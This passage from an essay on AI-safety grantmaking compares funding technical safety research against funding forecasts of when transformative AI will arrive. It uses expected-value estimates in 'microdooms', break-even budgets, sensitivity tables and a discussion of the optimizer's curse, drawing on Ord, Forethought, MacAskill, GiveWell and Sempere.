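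In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much impact. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a long project would do *k* times as much good as the best short one, but would be worthless if AI came first, it is the better choice when the chance of AI coming first is below 1 − 1/*k*. The long project therefore has to do more than 1.25 times as much good at Ord's 20%, and more than twice as much at 50%.

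A forecast that moves someone from 20% to 50% should therefore change their plans only if their long project is between 1.25 and 2 times as good as the alternative. For a project ten times as good, the threshold is 90%. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time. He acknowledges that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which is another reason to prefer short projects.

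A government can repeal a law but may not be able to undo what others did in response. Ord's example is American export controls on advanced chips. He says the White House considered the risk that they would push China to build its own chip industry, but was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. A forecast of that date would have been most useful to officials before they announced the controls, because lifting them now wouldn't close Chinese chip factories.

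Large computing facilities raise a similar problem. Suppose a safety group can buy computers for $10 million that will last five years, or rent the same capacity for $3 million a year. (These prices are invented, and the computers have no resale value.) If AI arrives in two years and ends the need for them, renting costs $6 million. If the group needs them for all five years, renting costs $15 million. Buying is cheaper on average unless the probability of the two-year case is above about 56%, so a forecast is useful if it might move the group's estimate across that threshold. Renting for the first few months would give the group time to get a forecast.

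### Arguments for concentrating on the next few years

A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years at about 50%, and thinks extra work achieves more in that case because the danger is greater, fewer people are preparing for it, and safeguards are easier to design for a world that looks like today's. The commenter also expects most of this work to remain useful if automation comes later, and thinks work designed for later automation would be less useful if it came early.

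Coefficient Giving has sped up its funding for similar reasons. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One of its teams is planning specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of arrival dates. It also expects a large increase in donations, and argues that organisations should start growing now so that they can use the new money well.

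A short deadline may favour work other than technical research. Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that with less time, researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time, so more people should work on slowing AI down. Research on safeguards that companies could install within months would still help, as would a forecast that led a company to fix a known weakness sooner.

### Arguments for preparing for a later date

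*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI research is automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It multiplies the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover by how good the future would be if a takeover were avoided. By this measure, preventing a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more with automation by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a few people are less likely to seize extreme power. The 2045 case scores lower than the 2035 case, largely because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

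Experienced researchers who can start immediately may still do more good by preparing for 2027, if they can reduce the risk by at least 30% to 50% more in that case. Forethought thinks many of them could. It is less convinced about funders, because new organisations would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. The 30% to 50% threshold is based mostly on guesses. In the copy of the note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, two researchers separately estimate the value of the future after 2027, and one estimate is almost five times the other. Their estimates of the ratio between the values for 2027 and 2035 are much closer.

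Forethought's argument affects the choice between S and L because microdooms measure only the reduction in probability. If a microdoom averted in the late case is worth 1.3 averted in the early case, the decision threshold rises from 38.5% to about 45%. The funder at even odds should still start with S, but is closer to the threshold. The value of the 70% forecast roughly doubles, from 0.55 to 1.1.

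Ord accepts that work aimed at an early arrival of AGI has special advantages, and he wants governments to do more of it. But he worries that people already working on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says that individuals don't each have to prepare for every plausible date, as long as someone is preparing for each one. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution should take it.

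### Saving money for later

Donors can also keep their money until they know more. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill makes the case for spending most philanthropic money during a period of very rapid AI progress rather than before it. He thinks investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold. By then, donors might also be able to pay AI systems to do the research. Saved money can go to whatever problem turns out to matter, so saving avoids the nearsightedness Ord described.

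Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that a large donor should give away 30% to 50% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, not the 5% in a draft by MacAskill. Manifund, which distributes grants and would like more donors to use it, points out that many future donors already own shares in AI companies. In its example, $1 billion might be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, that money would become $10 billion, which could be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. If influence is proportional to a donor's share of funding, the donor would have a fiftieth of the influence they have now.

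With logarithmic returns, the technical research example also depends on shares rather than absolute amounts, which supports Manifund's reply. The two sides are closer than their percentages suggest. MacAskill would still fund the best current opportunities, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and favours spending now to help donors give more effectively later. They disagree more about whether AI systems will be a good substitute for organisations that take years to build, and whether people will still have enough control by then to direct those systems.

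A forecast of when AI will arrive could change how fast a donor should spend. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simple model to recommend spending 5% of the money each year for the first decade if the median arrival date is ten years away. If the median is a hundred years away, the recommendation is to spend nothing for the first 50 years and about 1% a year after that. The model leaves out the time organisations need to grow, so it probably understates the case for starting early. A donor who already expects AI within about ten years would gain little from a forecast that moved the date by a year. That donor could start funding both forecasting and technical research now, while keeping some money for whichever turns out to need it.

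## A worked comparison of two teams

The funder with $2 million can now score the two teams side by side. All the inputs are illustrative, and most are invented.

The technical team adds five person-years to the 5,000 that other people will do on the same problem, and developers have a 40% chance of adopting a solution. As calculated earlier, the team averts about 1.1 microdooms (1.085 before rounding).

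The forecasting team predicts when advanced AI will arrive and is right 70% of the time. A second funder, at even odds between agendas S and L, could use the forecast to steer $10 million. It would be worth 0.55 microdooms if that funder were sure to follow it and had no other source. Uptake is 30%, the top of the range for a commissioned forecast, and there is a 50% chance that the information would not have come anyway. The team averts

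0.55 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.08 microdooms.

The technical team therefore averts about 13 times as many microdooms as the forecasting team. Neither score accounts for harm. Subtracting the one microdoom of possible harm considered earlier would cut the technical team's score to about 0.09, only slightly above the forecasting team's.

### The break-even steered budget

The forecasting team does so badly partly because it steers only five times its own cost. If its gains grow in proportion to the money it steers, it matches the technical team when the steered budget is

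$10 million × 1.085 / 0.0825 ≈ $130 million.

The team's $2 million is about 1.5% of that. The same percentage applies to smaller jobs, so a forecast for a single $10 million decision does more good than technical research if the forecast costs less than about $150,000. The team could therefore also break even by making 13 such forecasts a year for different funders, or one every four weeks.

The gain may grow more slowly than the budget, though, because returns diminish. If it grew with the square root of the budget, the break-even would be about $1.7 billion. Large budgets also attract other forecasters. If that raised the chance that the information would have come anyway from 50% to 75%, the break-even would double from $130 million to about $260 million. One person seldom controls even $130 million. Some of the funders who share control of it may already be 90% sure that AI will come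 early, and this forecast is worth nothing to them.

### Which inputs reverse the ranking

Each row of the table changes one illustrative input, except the row that combines full uptake with no other source.

| Change | Technical team (microdooms) | Forecasting team, steering $10 million (microdooms) | Break-even steered budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.08 | $130 million |
| Forecast right 80% of the time | 1.1 | 0.18 | $60 million |
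| Forecast right 60% of the time | 1.1 | 0 | None is large enough |
| Full uptake and no other source | 1.1 | 0.55 | $20 million |
| Uptake of 5% | 1.1 | 0.014 | $790 million |
| Second funder starts at 90% | 1.1 | 0 | None is large enough |
| 10% chance that developers adopt the solution | 0.27 | 0.08 | $33 million |
| 80% chance that developers adopt the solution | 2.2 | 0.08 | $260 million |
| Others do 500 person-years | 10.8 | 0.08 | $1.3 billion |
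| Others do 50,000 person-years | 0.11 | 0.08 | $13 million |

If the forecasting team steers only $10 million, it ranks below the technical team in every row of the table. Moving it ahead would take two of the table's changes together, such as a crowded technical problem and a forecast that is right 80% of the time. The chance of adoption would have to fall to about 3% to reverse the ranking by itself. A change in the steered budget could reverse it much more easily, because that budget could plausibly be anything from nothing to billions of dollars.

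People who prioritize technical research expect low uptake or a decision that no likely forecast would change. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Abramovitch finds hardly any decisions that forecasts improved. At 1% uptake, the break-even budget is $3.9 billion. Emrik's argument that direct work is best across a wide range of probabilities corresponds to the row that starts at 90%, where no budget is large enough to break even.

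Supporters of forecasting, such as Rosenberg, expect it to steer a large budget. If the forecasting team steers $1 billion, it averts about 8 microdooms, and it averts more than the technical team as long as uptake is above 4%.

Those who would fund only some forecasting think the inputs differ greatly between forecasts. With the table's figures, an 80% forecast commissioned for a specific decision breaks even at $60 million, and a 70% forecast published for no particular audience breaks even at $790 million. Sempere (2021), in *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, found a similar spread on one platform. He rated 200 random questions by how close they were to a decision, how well they suited forecasters and how much was at stake, then multiplied the ratings. Most questions would not directly influence any decision. He supposed that good forecasts on each of the ten best were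 worth $2,000 a year and that such questions held 80% of the total value, which made all the platform's questions worth about $225,000 a year. The $2,000 is an illustrative guess, and the total leaves out other benefits, such as having a community of forecasters ready when an emergency like COVID begins.

### A researcher and a government office

To compare careers, a researcher can divide both teams' scores by five. One person's technical work averts about 0.22 microdooms a year, and a forecaster matches that if their share of the steered budget is $26 million a year. Replaceability can change this figure. If 30% of the researcher's technical work would not have happened without them, compared with 60% of their forecasting, the share they need to steer falls to $13 million.

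Personal ability matters at least as much. Someone who raised a forecasting team's accuracy from 70% to 72% on $130 million of decisions would avert about 0.25 microdooms a year, slightly more than an average technical researcher. Few people can know in advance that they would improve a team this much, but their track record on public forecasting questions gives some indication.

A forecast can also steer the researcher's own career, where uptake should be close to 100%. Ten years at $400,000 a year is a $4 million budget. For someone at even odds between S and L, a 70% forecast would be worth 0.22 microdooms, about as much as an extra year of technical work. The researcher can get much of this benefit by reading forecasts others have already published.

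A government office mostly influences rules. Suppose an office has enough inspectors to enforce only one of two rules, and the rules' effects are 20 times those of S and L. A 70% forecast would add 11 microdooms if the office were sure to follow it and had no other source. If there is a 50% chance that the office has another source, the forecast adds more than the $2 million technical team only if the chance that the office follows it is above about 20%.

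That is a demanding figure for a public body. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, a review by Paal, concludes that methods from forecasting tournaments reliably improve accuracy but institutions don't widely use them in practical decisions. Even sympathetic organisations may not do much better. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a practitioner's account, says that many effective altruists like to read forecasts and enter tournaments, but their organisations struggle to use forecasting in their own decisions. An office that expects an uptake of 10% should probably pay for technical work, such as tests that its inspectors could use.

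The factor of 20 could be far too low. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked people how they would trade one kind of AI safety grant against another. A commenter objected that the respondents' answers valued a 5% improvement in American AI policy about as highly as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 13 technical academics. The commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought this greatly underrated a government that can make binding rules for all the leading labs. If the office's rules matter 200 times as much as S and L, an uptake of 2% is enough.

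### Does multiplying guesses give false precision?

A score of 1.1 microdooms comes from multiplying several guesses, though it looks like a measurement. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has long warned against ranking options by such products. Its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) gives the example of two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second. A funder who looks only at microdooms ignores the quality of the evidence, like a diner who looks only at the average rating and chooses the first.

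Picking the highest estimate makes the problem worse. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option that looks best will seem to be worth 0.85. Funders who avoid numbers have the same problem, since, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out, informal comparisons of grants also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

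#### Ranges and simulation

The funder can replace single numbers with ranges. Suppose the funder is 90% sure that the steered budget is between $10 million and $1 billion, that uptake is between 3% and 30%, and that other people will do between 500 and 50,000 person-years of technical work. The other inputs stay the same, and each uncertain input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The forecasting team then averts more risk than the technical team in about 25% of cases. On average it averts about 0.9 microdooms, compared with 2.6 for the technical team. Both averages are well above the medians because a few very favourable cases pull them up.

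So the funder can be moderately confident in the ranking even though both scores could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Sempere (2022), in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions*, expects that for most pairs of projects, someone who has studied them closely will be 70% to 85% sure which is better. He also argues that the calculations only have to be better than whatever people would otherwise use.

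Using ranges instead of single numbers doesn't prevent arithmetic mistakes. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) includes a quick estimate of how much GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reduces existential risk. Sempere multiplies a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that somebody builds it in Britain, a 90% chance that the builder is DeepMind, and a five-percentage-point rise in the chance that it goes well. He reports 8.1 basis points, but the product is 16.2. When he replaces the numbers with ranges, he reports 52 basis points and explains that such estimates often vary by a factor of ten. Recalculating the average from his ranges gives 5.2, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. With both errors corrected, the estimate with ranges is about two thirds lower than the first one, mainly because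 he also became less optimistic about GovAI's influence.

Simulation can't detect a badly chosen model either. If gains grow with the square root of the steered budget, every simulated case that assumes proportional growth will be wrong. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) acknowledges this limit and says GiveWell plans to use simulations mostly to find errors and remind staff how uncertain the results are. For example, GiveWell's best guess is that malaria nets in Uganda do 18 times as much good as giving people cash, but the middle half of its range runs from 7 to 27 times.

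#### Discounting the more speculative estimate

The 2011 post recommends combining each estimate with a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected before seeing the estimate. Under bell-curve assumptions, the adjusted score is

prior + *w* × (estimate − prior),

where *w* is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. The shakier an estimate is, the closer its adjusted score will be to the prior.

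Suppose the forecasting team expects to steer $200 million, so it scores 1.65 microdooms to the technical team's 1.1. The funder thinks a typical $2 million safety grant averts 0.5 microdooms, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the technical estimate has an error of 0.5 and the forecasting estimate has an error of 1.5, *w* is 0.5 for the technical team and 0.1 for the forecasting team. The adjusted scores are then 0.8 for the technical team and 0.6 for the forecasting team, which reverses the ranking.

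But the prior is a guess. If grants vary more than the funder assumed, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the forecasting team is narrowly ahead again, with an adjusted score of 1.08 against 1.03. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, argues that people have no good source for these probabilities. It proposes looking for a result that is good enough and robust to error, instead of the one with the highest estimate.

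GiveWell prefers to adjust individual inputs rather than a final score, because people have better intuitions about the inputs. It counts only 13% of the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income, since nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. The critic Noah Haber wanted GiveWell to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of each range. GiveWell replied that this would penalise programmes twice for the same doubts. The forecasting team's estimated uptake has already come down from 40% to 30% in view of the evidence, so its funder should be careful not to mark the team down again for the same reason.

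#### Comparing break-even conditions

A break-even condition avoids some of these difficulties. The funder only has to judge whether the forecast would steer more or less than about $130 million, and doesn't have to believe that the teams avert 1.1 and 0.08 microdooms. Errors that change both scores by the same factor also cancel out. If AI is only a tenth as dangerous as the example assumes, both scores fall tenfold and the break-even stays the same.

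The $130 million figure depends on guesses about accuracy, uptake and the amount of other technical work, so the funder should calculate it with several values of each. If the results range from $60 million to $260 million and the forecast could steer only $20 million, the technical team is the better choice. If the forecast could steer $100 million, the comparison is too close to settle without better estimates.

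### Asking people to compare projects directly

A funder could also skip the model and ask experienced people how much more valuable one project is than another. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to do this for 15 pieces of research, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher used an app to compare two pieces at a time and entered the ratio of their values.

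The researchers broadly agreed on how to rank the pieces by value, but not on the size of the differences. One researcher's values spanned about five orders of magnitude and another's spanned more than twelve. Individuals also contradicted themselves. One researcher's chain of comparisons implied that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he put the ratio at 33. The researchers had spent only an hour or two on the task, and more time might have made their answers more consistent.

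In the experiment with Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants, six researchers compared nine AI safety grants, including technical projects and a grant to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive. Most of them made two sets of estimates, one with the app and one with a tree that compared each grant with a reference grant. The same person's two 90% ranges for a grant often didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, the researchers' final ranges mostly overlapped with each other. Sempere treats this as weak evidence of accuracy because group pressure could also have produced it.

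One researcher thought that a year's work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, reduced existential risk by 0.03%, or 300 microdooms. That is about 1,400 times the figure for an average person-year in the running example. Funders of better-measured work can agree far more closely. Coefficient Giving found in 2025 that its cost-effectiveness estimates for GiveWell's grants were, on average, only 1.11 times GiveWell's own.

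Direct comparison took about three to five hours per grant in Sempere's experiment, which would cost under $1,000 at the running example's salaries. He recommends it for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he prefers an explicit model of how a project would have its effect. A $2 million grant seems important enough to justify building such a model and using direct comparison as a check.

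### A procedure for funders

A funder could work through the choice in this order.

1. Draw up the same list of decisions and current plans as for ranking forecasting questions, and add how much money each decision-maker could still move.
2. Give every input a low, middle and high value, with a reason. Make any sceptical adjustments here, and make them once.
3. Calculate the break-even steered budget and compare it with the total in the list, after subtracting the cost of any delay. Stop if the answer is clear.
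4. If it isn't, find out more about the input most likely to reverse the ranking. Barrett suggests a similar approach to catastrophic risks in general, with a broad and shallow model first and more detail wherever the value of information is highest.
5. Ask a few informed people to compare the two grants separately, then have them discuss the largest differences.
6. Check that the better team also beats other uses of the money. The technical team costs about $1.8 million per microdoom. Sempere cites an estimate that funders should be willing to pay between $1 million and $10 million.
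7. Before making the grant, write down which decisions should change, how likely each change is, and when to check.

If the funder chooses the technical team, it should record which developers it expects to adopt the result and by when. It can then check those expectations later, as GiveWell has started doing with its past estimates. In a webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better* (GiveWell, 2026), GiveWell staff discuss a programme that turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as they had expected, and one of them calls the estimates they make before a grant "pretty noisy". A funder can see whether a plan changed or a company installed a safeguard, although nobody can count averted AI catastrophes.

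Even a short record can correct a bad guess about uptake. Suppose the funder thinks uptake is equally likely to be 30% or 5%, and then ten forecasts recommend changes and nobody makes any of them. That would happen about 3% of the time if uptake were 30% and 60% of the time if it were 5%, so the funder should be about 95% sure of the lower figure. At 5%, the break-even is $790 million. In the running example only half of all forecasts recommend a change, so the funder would need about 20 forecasts to get ten that do.
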